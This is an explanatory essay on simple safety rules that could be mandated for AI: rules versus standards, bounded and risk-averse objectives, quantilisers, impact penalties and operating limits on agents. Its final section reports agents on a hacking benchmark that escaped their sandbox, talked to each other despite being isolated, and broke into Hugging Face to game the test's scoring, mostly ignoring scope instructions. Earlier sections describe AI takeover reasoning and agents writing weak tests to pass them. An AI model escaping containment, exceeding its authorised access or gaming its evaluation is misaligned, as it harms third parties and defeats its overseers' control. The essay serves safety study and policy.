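# Simple safety rules for AI that governments, companies and militaries could mandate, and how they are enforced

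## What is a social heuristic for AI safety, and who could impose one?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Much of the technical work is unfinished, and researchers disagree about how to give a capable system the right goals and how to tell from outside whether they have succeeded. Companies keep building and selling these systems, so there is demand for safety measures that can be used before those questions are settled. Some are simple rules, such as giving a system a goal it can finish, or never running a system that cannot be switched off.

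A social heuristic is a short rule of conduct that people can follow and check without settling the theory behind it. In AI safety, it is a rule about how people build or run AI systems. An everyday example is "don't drink and drive". A driver can obey it without knowing how alcohol slows reactions or estimating the risk of a crash, and the driver's friends can easily see whether the driver is following it.

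"Social heuristic" is not an established term in AI policy. Policy writers usually use plainer terms for the same ideas, such as "rule", "requirement" or "safety practice". The field's vocabulary is also unsettled more generally. In the literature review *Advanced AI governance*, Maas (2023) describes a community that lacks internal and external clarity about its research programmes.

### Why a rule of thumb can do better than calculation

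Taking a drunk friend's car keys used to be awkward. Anna Salamon (2025), in *Ethical Design Patterns*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, credits the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving with changing that, largely by spreading phrases. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" made taking the keys an act of care instead of a personal power struggle. "Designated driver" answered the objection that people still have to get home. Laws also punished drunk drivers and sometimes held bartenders responsible, until people's own interests were mostly aligned with the safety of strangers.

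More broadly, Salamon thinks that people who try to do good on a big scale by working out the consequences of each act separately will often misjudge even whether an act helps or harms. She says that price controls meant to make a thing affordable typically backfire, and that a fair number of efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI have backfired too. She compares the method to writing a large program with no structure, where every new line can interact with every old one and soon nobody can keep track of the whole program. Programmers avoid this by using design patterns, standard arrangements that keep the parts from interfering with each other.

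Shared ethical rules serve the same purpose among people. In Salamon's example, because "don't steal" is in force and everyone knows who owns what, a person who buys tea can predict that they will have tea, and the purchase upsets nobody else's plans. A shared rule therefore saves effort and, when enough people keep it, also makes the situation itself easier to predict.

It is uncertain how far this argument applies to AI. Salamon's essay relies on cases and offers no measurements. It does not estimate how many deaths the drink-driving campaign prevented or separate the effect of the phrases from the effect of the laws, and rules that worked are easier to remember than rules that failed. According to Salamon, people learn which heuristics to trust by following or ignoring them and noticing what happens later. Police and hospitals see the results of drink-driving every weekend, but an AI catastrophe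 has not happened and might happen only once, so the evidence for a rule about AI has to come from lesser incidents or from the record of other industries.

Rules can also conflict, as honesty and kindness often do. People manage these conflicts with what Salamon calls bridging heuristics, such as the white lie, which settle in advance which rule gives way and where. Another example is *pikuach nefesh*, the Jewish principle that saving a life overrides the Sabbath. She has not yet found an adequate bridge for the conflict that matters most to AI mandates. It is between the idea that society probably shouldn't let companies build something if most experts give it more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the rule that nobody should seek central control of technology or research, because such control enables tyranny. She cites the investor Peter Thiel, who worries that a totalitarian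 government will use existential risk as an excuse to seize power, and Alexandros Marinos, a former sympathiser with AI safety efforts, who now argues that safety can serve as cover for power the government wants anyway.

Salamon accepts that putting survival ahead of the fear of tyranny may sometimes be the best course, but thinks it has serious drawbacks. A safety movement that ignores this fear makes tyranny somewhat more likely, turns people who hate tyranny into opponents, and may mistake power-seekers for allies. She would bet "at decent odds" that the two concerns can be reconciled, though she admits that she doesn't fully know why such reconciliations tend to be possible, and that opinion on Covid policy moved the other way. If she is right, "designated driver" is the phrase to copy, and a rule about AI stands a better chance if it includes an answer for people who fear the enforcer.

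### Rules and standards

The slogan "don't drink and drive" is short for a law that sets a blood-alcohol limit that police can test for. Lawyers call this kind of law a rule, meaning that its requirements are settled before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as "act with reasonable care", a judge decides afterwards what was required. Legislators have the same choice for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human input. A legislator could write a rule, such as "stop every run after 24 hours", or a standard, such as "take reasonable care when running agents".

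Someone has to work out what careful conduct is, and the choice between a rule and a standard decides who does that work and when. With the 24-hour rule, the legislator does it in advance by finding out why the limit should be 24 hours rather than 6 or 72. A company can then comply by using a timer, and an inspector can check the log. The standard takes little work to write, but every company then has to work out what reasonable care means for its own systems, and a court has to work it out again when something goes wrong. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, describes this pattern and concludes that people are more likely to obey the law when they can find out, with little effort or expense, how it applies to an act they are considering.

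Suppose a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard but saves *c* each time somebody applies it to plan or judge an act. After *n* applications, the rule is cheaper if *n* × *c* is greater than *W*. If the extra drafting costs a million dollars and each application saves a hundred, the rule breaks even at ten thousand applications. For a duty that arises once per frontier model release, the savings may never cover the drafting, because no company releases ten thousand such models. If the duty applies to every run of a widely used agent, the rule could break even in a day.

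That sum leaves out mistakes. A 24-hour limit halts a harmless calculation that needs thirty hours, and it does nothing about an agent that does its damage in ten minutes. Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. Kaplow also distinguishes how simple a law is from whether its content is set in advance. "Act with reasonable care" is four words long but is still a standard, while tax codes run to hundreds of pages and consist largely of rules. A social heuristic worth mandating needs to be short and have its content settled in advance, and many short statements about AI meet only the first condition.

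Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this literature to frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. They call Kaplow's standards "principles" and treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum. One of their sample rules is that a developer must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This has the form of a rule, but "evaluate" leaves open many of the same questions as "reasonable", including who does the evaluating, how hard they must try and what counts as a fail. A version that named a test protocol would answer these questions, but it would go out of date when the protocol did.

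For that reason Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to begin mostly with principles, oversee closely how companies apply them, and add rules as they learn. They list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that anyone who contests them might prefer more rules from the start. The assumption most open to doubt is that regulators with limited expertise and information are still better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. This may well be true, but a regulator who knows less than the company will also find it hard to dispute the company's claim that its practices are adequate.

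The small number of frontier developers makes this worry more serious. Under a standard, a regulator can watch what firms do, infer how much care costs them, and set the required level accordingly. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that firms which are large relative to their market will then adjust their conduct to move the final standard in their favor. They cannot influence a rule fixed in advance this way. The paper's applications come from financial regulation, but frontier AI, with its handful of very large companies, also fits the description.

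*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) gives a reason to doubt the usual view that rules are easier to enforce than standards. Enforcement costs money, and states sometimes don't bother. If an agent runs for 30 hours under a 24-hour rule and the state does nothing, every developer learns that the state is weak. If a company is somewhat careless under a standard and the state does nothing, the company can't tell whether the regulator is weak or thought the conduct acceptable, so it may go on complying to be safe. A legislature that passes a clear rule but funds no inspectors could therefore end up with less compliance than a vague standard would have brought.

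### Where a safety measure acts

Proposals for AI safety are much older than the current laws. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed the ideas then on offer for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They divided the proposals into three categories:

- Societal proposals act on people and institutions. Governments might regulate research, for instance, or set up review boards, or ban the technology.
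- External constraints restrict a system from the outside, as when its operators confine it to an isolated computer or wipe its memory after each job.
- Internal constraints belong to the design. A developer might build a system that only answers questions, or one that learns human values.

A mandate is a rule imposed by a body that can punish or exclude those who break it, by law, contract or command. Passing one is always a societal measure, but the mandate can require a constraint from any of these categories, and the choice greatly affects how hard compliance is to inspect. An inspector can examine an isolated computer, but examining a system's values is much harder. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a system with the wrong goals could behave correctly for as long as people were trying to instil the right ones. They rate value learning among the most promising approaches for the long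 term, but a mandate to "give the system good values" would be a standard, and no court would know how to apply it.

External constraints are easier to inspect, but Sotala and Yampolskiy reported in 2014 that nearly all the writers they surveyed thought such constraints might buy time with less advanced systems and would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. Those writers relied on argument because nobody had a general-purpose system to test the claim on.

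### Five tests for a rule fit to be mandated

Drink-driving, the economics of legal rules and older safety literature together suggest what to look for in a rule before anyone imposes it.

1. People can state it briefly. Engineers, ministers and journalists all have to carry the same version in their heads. When Salamon describes how an official might found a postal service that stays true to its purpose, an early step is to find an especially memorable phrasing of that purpose.

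2. An outsider can check it. A breath test works because the officer does not have to take the driver's word. If only the developer can tell whether it has kept the rule, the public has a promise and not much else.

3. Developers can afford to comply. The extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system safe is known as the alignment tax, and a high one invites evasion. Sotala and Yampolskiy favour cheap, off-the-shelf confinement software on these grounds: it might reach project teams that would never have made a major investment in security.

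4. It is hard to satisfy in letter only. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that regulation may fail if developers keep to the letter of the law while privately regarding it as an annoying hindrance. Schuett and colleagues have the same failure in mind when they say that specific rules can lead to box-ticking. This test pulls against the demand for easy checking, because the more mechanical the check, the easier it is to prepare for the check and nothing else. It also limits the case for cheap safeguards, since a team that has installed one may conclude that it has done its duty.

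5. It still helps if the theory behind it is wrong. In Vienna in the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had strong evidence that doctors could greatly reduce a death rate of about 7% among women in childbirth by washing their hands in a chlorinated lime solution. Germ theory was not yet known. The washing worked anyway, and would have worked under any explanation a doctor cared to give for it. (Semmelweis's hospital dismissed him, as Salamon recounts, so a rule can pass this test and still find no takers.)

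### The candidates, and the bodies that could impose them

Five candidate rules cover most of what a legislator, a company board or a defence ministry might require. The table below states each as a slogan, which still needs a precise threshold like the blood-alcohol limit for drivers. The last column classifies what each rule orders, using Sotala and Yampolskiy's categories.

| Candidate | The rule in a sentence | What it orders |
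|---|---|---|
| Bounded objectives | Give the system a goal it can fully meet, or limit the time, resources or effect of pursuing it. | Internal constraint |
| Operating limits | Restrict what a running system may do, spend, reach or change, whatever its goal. | External constraint |
| Shutoff capability | Do not run a system unless you have tested your ability to restrict, suspend or stop it. | External constraint |
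| Outside testing before release | Have an independent body test the model before the public gets it. | Societal measure |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities promptly when a system causes serious harm or comes close to it. | Societal measure |

A government can require a licence, proof of insurance or a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) in advance. After a breach, it can fine the developer, expose it to lawsuits or order the system off the market. A company can bind its own staff through a frontier safety policy, a published statement of which capabilities would trigger which safeguards, and can bind suppliers and customers by contract. A military can order its own forces to follow a rule and refuse to buy from suppliers who won't.

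## What does it mean to bound an AI system's objective?

A computer told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can never finish. More processors and storage always help, so a system capable enough to acquire them has a reason to keep doing so. Erland Wittkotter and Roman Yampolskiy use this example in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) to show how a harmless goal can turn harmful, since the goal leaves out the interests of the people who were using those processors for something else. Bounding the objective is meant to remove the reason for endless acquisition.

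The argument is older than current AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) applied it to a chess-playing robot. Omohundro thinks that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a post on his website, *rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he explains that it would acquire resources because it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many of the same means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for very different final goals.

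Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would do, and concluded that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose survival or resource acquisition. A critic replied that none of his models contain an action resembling resource acquisition, and that a model with a single choice misses the point because resources matter for later choices. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since money is worth little to someone who will never get to spend it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that machines didn't go through natural selection and so needn't have any interest in self-preservation. But Omohundro's robot would have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct, if it worked out that it can't win chess games while it is off.

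### Why a cap on the goal is not enough

An obvious fix is to give the system a finite target, such as "make at least 100 paperclips". (Paperclips are the field's usual example of a goal that seems harmless.) Suppose the system is an expected-utility maximiser, which means it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the plan with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An outcome with at least 100 paperclips has a utility of 1, and any other outcome has a utility of 0.

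The system can run a paperclip machine for an hour, which succeeds with probability 0.99, or it can first seize more factories, a private power supply and a security force, which raises the probability to 0.9999. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so each plan's expected utility equals its probability of success, and the maximiser picks the second plan. The extra factories insure against fires, power cuts and people who might interfere, even though the system needs no more paperclips than before. Even with 100 paperclips in the box, there is a tiny chance that it miscounted, so it can always raise its expected utility slightly by building better instruments and counting again.

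The cap still protects people while a system is too weak to be confident of winning. To a maximiser that values every paperclip equally, a 1% chance of seizing enough factories to make a billion paperclips is worth ten million paperclips on average, against 99 for the modest plan. It will therefore attempt a takeover that almost certainly fails. The capped system will attempt one only if it thinks the chance of success is above 99%. That protection disappears as the system's confidence approaches certainty.

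Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a practical proposal out of this. Forethought, a research organisation, wants companies to train AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them, following the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1. Now suppose this AI has turned out with goals its developers never intended. It thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and it sees a 51% chance that people will honour an offer to pay it for cooperating. An offer of $394 is enough, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) comes to slightly more than 0.5, and a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth no more than 0.5. Forethought works this out at about ten cents a day.

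If the AI puts its chance of takeover at 52% instead, no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts this and aims the proposal at AIs that come before the extremely powerful ones. It also warns that an AI made too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for a larger but less certain wage. Nobody can safely train a model on a real opportunity to take over the world, so developers would have to train on small gambles and hope that the risk aversion carries over. In Forethought's early experiments on language models, it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. This is encouraging, but a language model's answer about a takeover it can't attempt is weak evidence of what it would do if it could.

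In these examples the limit is part of the goal. A legislator might more naturally think of it as a separate rule, but the writer Scott Alexander argues against this. He imagines a paperclip maximiser with a built-in rule against making more than 10,000 paperclips per day. The system still scores higher the more paperclips it makes, so it has a reason to get around the rule. It could delete the rule, or build other maximisers that lack it. It could make giant paperclips that fall apart into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth faster until a day lasts a fraction of a second. Alexander compares the system to a businessman who wants only money, and so pays the tax the law strictly requires and shelters the rest. A patriotic businessman who values paying tax would not look for a shelter.

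This shows that a limit should go inside the objective. Suppose the designers give the system one point per paperclip, up to 10,000 a day. It then gets no extra points for exceeding the limit, or for speeding up the day if the designers define a day in seconds. But it still gains from making tomorrow's 10,000 more certain, so it again has a reason for the security force.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets some threshold and looking no further. A satisficing paperclip system with a threshold of 0.95 could stop at the modest plan, since 0.99 is above that threshold.

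It could also stop at the plan to seize factories, which clears the threshold too. The definition doesn't specify which acceptable plan to take, so the outcome depends on the order in which the system considers them. A designer might try to remove this ambiguity by telling the system to maximise its chance of clearing the threshold, but that would recreate the 100-paperclip system. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that the system would then be maximising a new utility function, worth 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

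Armstrong worries that a satisficer may not remain one. Nothing in its objective requires it to, and becoming a maximiser or building one is a very effective way to reach a modest target. If the satisficer built a maximiser, it would reach its own target, but the maximiser might go on gathering resources with nobody supervising it.

Later work also tries to prevent overshooting. In *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, the simplest kind of goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a set target, so exceeding the target counts as a miss. A system with a target of 100 paperclips then has no reason to make a billion. But it could still choose a plan with a 1% chance of making 10,000 and a 99% chance of making none, because the expected value is exactly 100. A designer who wants to rule out such plans has to add another condition.

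### Deadlines and short horizons

A designer can also limit how long a system has to benefit from what it does. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposes a shutdown timer in *A list of core AI safety problems*. A system that will shut down tonight has little to gain from seizing a continent's factories if it can't use them until next year. The timer also gives people regular chances to change course, although whether a developer can reliably stop a running system is a separate problem.

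The protection depends on how much longer a system needs to do damage than to finish its task. A one-hour deadline does little to deter a system from breaking into a thousand computers if it can do so in ten minutes and they help with the job. Stopping the system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Dalrymple himself says that a timer is useful only if the other safeguards keep most people physically and mentally intact until it expires.

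Developers can apply a similar idea during training. In myopic training, they never adjust the model based on outcomes beyond a short horizon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If the developer rewards the agent for the final result, it can learn to write weak tests because they are easier to pass. Farquhar and colleagues put the two steps in separate training horizons, so the agent's reward for writing the tests did not depend on whether its program later passed them.

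The first step still needs a reward, and Farquhar and colleagues used an overseer's approval. Weak tests don't look especially useful, so they don't score especially well even if the overseer misses the trick. In the researchers' experiments, the combination prevented several kinds of multi-step cheating.

A crude version of myopic training may produce agents that can't plan far ahead, and customers want agents that can. Approval feedback is meant to reduce this problem, since the overseer can reward a step for being part of a good long plan. But then the system can't learn a strategy whose merits the overseer fails to see, and a very capable system might still learn to win approval it doesn't deserve. DeepMind's researchers nevertheless name the approach as the notable exception among methods for limiting optimisation, most of which nobody had tested in frontier systems when they wrote.

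### Penalties for changing the world

Impact penalties go after side effects directly, by subtracting points for changing things that the task doesn't require. The difficulty is to say what counts as a change, since every action moves some air around. Alexander Turner's answer, attainable utility preservation, is to measure how an action alters what the system would be able to achieve if it had other goals. In a common form, the system's reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

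*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the ordinary reward for the task. The designer picks *n* auxiliary goals, which can be quite arbitrary, and *Q*ᵢ is how much of goal *i* the system could expect to achieve from then on. ∅ means doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal, the formula takes the absolute difference between what the system could achieve after acting and after doing nothing. The number λ sets how heavily the average difference counts.

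The formula penalises the system both for smashing a machine, which reduces its ability to pursue goals that need the machine, and for seizing a factory, which increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. The designer never has to write down what people value.

The paperclip example shows the arithmetic, if we treat each plan as a single action. Suppose the modest plan changes the system's other abilities by 0.01 on average and the plan to seize factories changes them by 0.5. With λ = 1, the modest plan scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the factory plan scores 0.9999 − 0.5 = 0.4999. The modest plan scores higher for any λ above about 0.02.

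Someone still has to choose λ. If it is too low, the penalty has no effect on the system's behavior, and if it is too high, the system won't act at all. The right value depends on the task, so a regulator couldn't simply mandate one value for every system. The penalty also treats welcome and unwelcome effects alike, so it would discourage a system from curing a disease, because a cure changes a great deal. Turner tested the method in simple grid-based games, where "do nothing" is an available move with a clear meaning. Its meaning is less clear for a system that is already driving a truck.

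Dalrymple's own plan includes a related penalty for moving the world away from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted, but he identifies a flaw in it. A system that loses points whenever the world departs from the expected course has a reason to take control of everything, even things unrelated to its task, to keep them on course. That would include controlling people, since much of what might depart from the expected course is human behavior.

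His remedy is to give the system a model of the world that doesn't assign definite probabilities to what people will do. The system then has to plan for the worst case, and he thinks the most effective way to keep the worst case mild is to leave people alone. He told a commenter that the penalty and the uncertain model together would also steer the system away from influencing people with propaganda. The commenter asked how the penalty could forbid propaganda but allow the countless knock-on effects of anything useful the system does. Another reader suggested that a plan with a short time limit would be less likely to change people's values, but admitted that this didn't directly answer the question. Dalrymple's list doesn't define the penalty precisely, and this looks like the largest gap in the proposal.

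### Choosing at random from the better plans

Quantilisation relies on most ordinary actions being safe. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as everything a human might do, weighted by how likely a human is to do it. The system ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random.

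Suppose the trusted distribution contains a thousand equally likely plans, and one of them is a catastrophe that scores higher than the rest. A maximiser picks it every time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best hundred plans, so it picks the catastrophe one time in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, compares this to taking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple in it. The person will very likely be fine, even without inspecting any apples.

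The guarantee is more general than the example. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an exact definition. Each action above the cut-off gets its trusted probability divided by *q*, actions below the cut-off get nothing, and actions exactly at the cut-off share what is left in proportion to their trusted probabilities. So no action ever becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *P*(*x*) is the trusted probability of action *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing it, and *c*(*x*) is its cost, which can't be negative, then

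Σ *Q*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ Σ (*P*(*x*)/*q*)*c*(*x*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*)

The left side is the expected cost of using the quantiliser, and the last sum is the expected cost of the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.1 and a base cost of 0.001, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.01. With *q* = 0.01 it could be as much as 0.1. The main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but humans rarely do it, so a quantiliser rarely picks it.

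A quantiliser depends on a trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where one would come from. Human behaviour is a natural candidate for tasks that humans already do. But if no human has ever cured a certain disease, the best tenth of human attempts may contain no cure. For some goals, every high-scoring action is harmful, so the quantiliser will choose a harmful one.

Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.01 under the trusted distribution, so that the whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion. A quantiliser that makes a fresh choice at every step can make each step ten times more likely. That makes the sequence a hundred thousand times more likely, raising its probability to one in a hundred thousand. If the quantiliser chose a whole plan at once, the factor would stay at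 ten, but the designer would need a trusted distribution of whole plans. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

Techniques similar to parts of this idea are already in common use. One approximation is to sample *N* actions from the trusted distribution and take the best, which makes no action more than *N* times as likely as it was under that distribution. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction to the subject, notes that when developers train language models on human ratings, they usually include a penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty limits average drift but doesn't cap how much likelier a particular bad answer can become, so Taylor's guarantee doesn't apply. How to train a true quantiliser is an open problem, according to a 2026 discussion of risk-averse AIs on Forethought's newsletter.

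DeepMind's researchers are pessimistic about both satisficing and quantilisation. They expect these methods to restrict planning on every task, including harmless ones, and to reduce performance significantly, so they don't expect the benefits to justify the loss. This is a forecast rather than a measured result, but it comes from a company that would bear the loss in performance itself.

### Two cases for restraint

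Dalrymple thinks a bounded objective can work if designers combine several bounds. He wants powerful AI to do a handful of limited constructive jobs, such as supplying clean water, while avoiding catastrophe. This would give people more time to work on the harder question of what AI should ultimately value. The AI itself could still be powerful, but it would produce plans inside a sealed computing environment, and only plans that pass a check would come out.

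His answer to the paperclip example is to cap the probability of success as well as the goal. More power can nearly always make success a bit more certain, so he would stop giving credit for extra certainty above a reasonable level, for example 98%. The modest plan at 0.99 and the plan to seize factories at 0.9999 then both score 0.98. This removes the system's reason to prefer the seizure but gives it no reason to avoid it, so he also adds the timer and the penalty for disturbing the world. He wants the score to cover everything that happens along the way, not just the final state, because otherwise a good outcome could justify any way of reaching it.

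Dalrymple would check a plan using formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a design meets a written specification. The proof would put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A commenter doubted that this is feasible even in principle, because a model of the real world has far too many states to check. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods won't scale well and said that the hard part is building the model of the world. He also pointed out that if the proof isn't strong enough, the plan stays in the box, so failure would be disappointing but not disastrous. That is a good property for a safety scheme, but it means the scheme could be safe and still never produce any clean water.

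The second case for restraint is more political. Its advocates object to scope-sensitive goals, where more is always better, such as maximising profit or spreading one's values across space. They give finding a cure for cancer as an example of a goal that isn't scope-sensitive. They would accept an AI whose goals differ somewhat from its operators' goals, as long as gaining ever more power wouldn't help the AI achieve them.

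They argue that making an AI loyal to its operators doesn't help everyone else. If a loyal AI pursues a scope-sensitive goal for one company or government, that party's values could govern the future. Only one set of values can win, so most people's would lose, and even the winners should doubt that their present values deserve to be permanent. If every powerful AI had limited aims, values could keep changing through argument and competition, as they always have. Limiting every powerful AI may appeal to people who fear that AI safety will become an excuse for tyranny, because the limits would apply to the systems of whoever is in charge.

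One reader of this argument asked about two AIs, one whose goal is to write a detailed plan to maximise a company's profit and another whose goal is to carry it out. Each has a job it can finish, and together they maximise profit. I don't see how a definition that looks at one system at a time can rule out this arrangement. Companies already divide work among many systems.

The more common objection is that restrained AIs won't be competitive. A company whose system stops once its results are good enough may lose customers to one whose system keeps going, and a single careless developer could build the unrestrained system that everyone else has given up. The advocates reply that there will be plenty of buyers because most people's own goals are limited, and that other safety measures also put developers at a disadvantage. DeepMind's researchers offer some support, arguing that most of what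 people want from AI, such as curing diseases, takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. A system that carries out well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources therefore arguably gives up little of value.

None of this deals with careless developers. The advocates suggest that restrained AIs could together hold back an unrestrained one, though they concede that this would probably take more AIs than if they were fully loyal to humanity. Dalrymple would have governments almost everywhere enforce limits on computing power. Both cases for restraint therefore seem to need a mandate, or at least broad agreement among competitors.

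### What an inspector could read

To enforce a mandate, inspectors need something to check. Capped scores, impact penalties and quantilisers all begin with a utility function that the designer has written down, so an inspector could in principle check the file for the cap. Developers of current language models don't write such a function. They train a network to predict text and then adjust it with rewards, which may come from human ratings or from automatic checks on whether an answer is correct. The finished model is a huge collection of numbers, with no written goal among them.

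Capping the reward might not bound the model's objective, because a model can learn a goal that differs from the one its developers rewarded. If a developer stops awarding points after the hundredth paperclip, the model may learn the goal of making a hundred paperclips, or the goal of making paperclips with no cap. The two goals would look the same in training if the model never had the chance to make more than a hundred. Forethought expects the preferences of real AIs to be messy, depend on context, and fit no simple utility function well.

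Companies publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how they want their models to behave. A company could write in one that its model must not seek more resources than a task needs, but an inspector could tell only from the model's behaviour whether training had achieved this. An inspector could also check training records to confirm that the developer used a short horizon or a penalty for drift, but the records would not show what the model would do with a factory.

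## What limits can be set on agents that have no written objective?

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add ordinary software, called a harness, which picks out requests in the text such as "run this command" or "open this page", carries them out and returns the results to the model. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or something stops it. The agent can act only through the harness and the machine it runs on. Engineers built both, so they can put operating limits there, even though they cannot cap or quantilise an objective that nobody wrote down.

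An operator can limit at least seven things:

| Limit on | How software can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Running time | A timer outside the model ends the run. |
| Steps | The harness counts actions and stops at a set number. |
| Spending | A prepaid account declines any charge above its balance. |
| Computing power | The operator allots a fixed number of processors, or of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). |
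| Network access | A firewall blocks every connection that is not on an approved list. |
| Credentials | The operator hands over only the passwords and access keys that the job needs. |
| Systems it may touch | All other machines refuse requests from the agent's account. |

An operator can impose any of these limits in two ways. It can tell the model about the limit, usually in the prompt, and rely on the model's training to make it comply, or it can have the surrounding software enforce it. For a four-hour limit, the operator could write "Please stop after four hours" in the prompt or set a timer that ends the run.

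An inspector can verify an enforced limit fairly directly, by reading the firewall's settings, trying a forbidden connection from inside the agent's sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) and checking the logs of past runs. With a told limit, the inspector can confirm that the sentence is in the prompt, but can only find out whether the model obeys it by running the model many times and counting breaches. If 300 independent test runs produce no breach, the inspector can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 1%, and only under conditions like those of the test. At a rate of 1%, a company running 10,000 agents once each would have about 100 breaches.

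Limits given to an agent as instructions can be useful because some rules are hard to turn into software. A firewall can block a website, but it can't detect whether a message to a stranger is honest or manipulative.

### A coding agent with four hours and $50

Suppose a company assigns an agent to fix bugs in one repository (a store of program code and its history). A timer ends the run after four hours, a prepaid account caps spending at $50, and the agent's access key opens only that repository. Software enforces all three limits.

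If the agent takes an action every ten seconds, the timer allows 1,440 actions. The timer keeps the agent from spending a week on a bug it can't fix and trying ever stranger approaches. A time limit can't prevent quick damage, such as the deletion of a repository. It also stops only the agent's own run. A program the agent scheduled for midnight will still start, and the next agent can read any notes the first one left in the repository.

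The $50 has to cover the model's running costs and anything it buys. At $10 per million tokens, it pays for at most five million tokens, so the agent can't run up a bill for thousands of dollars or rent a large number of computers. But the limit doesn't stop it from using free resources on the internet, including passwords that people have carelessly published. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a company that starts a thousand such agents has authorised $50,000 of spending. And an agent can cause losses far larger than its budget, for example by making a faulty change to a shop's checkout page that stops sales.

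The access key protects the company's other code and its payroll, but the agent can still put bad code in the repository, which will reach every customer who installs the next version unless somebody reviews the change first. The key also controls only what the agent can do on this company's servers, so an agent with an open internet connection could still message strangers or attack somebody else's server.

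The company therefore needs a fourth limit, on the agent's network access. But an agent with no connection often can't do its job, because programmers build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that people publish online. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent reach only one internal server, which fetches packages for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had made this compromise before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a test environment with no direct internet access, where an internal server supplied packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet.

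The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each was given a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to get a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do, and it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. Many of the 898 tasks may be impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

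The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI, they found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could exploit it.

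These agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One agent declined because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using credentials it had no right to use, but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had suggested it dropped the idea.

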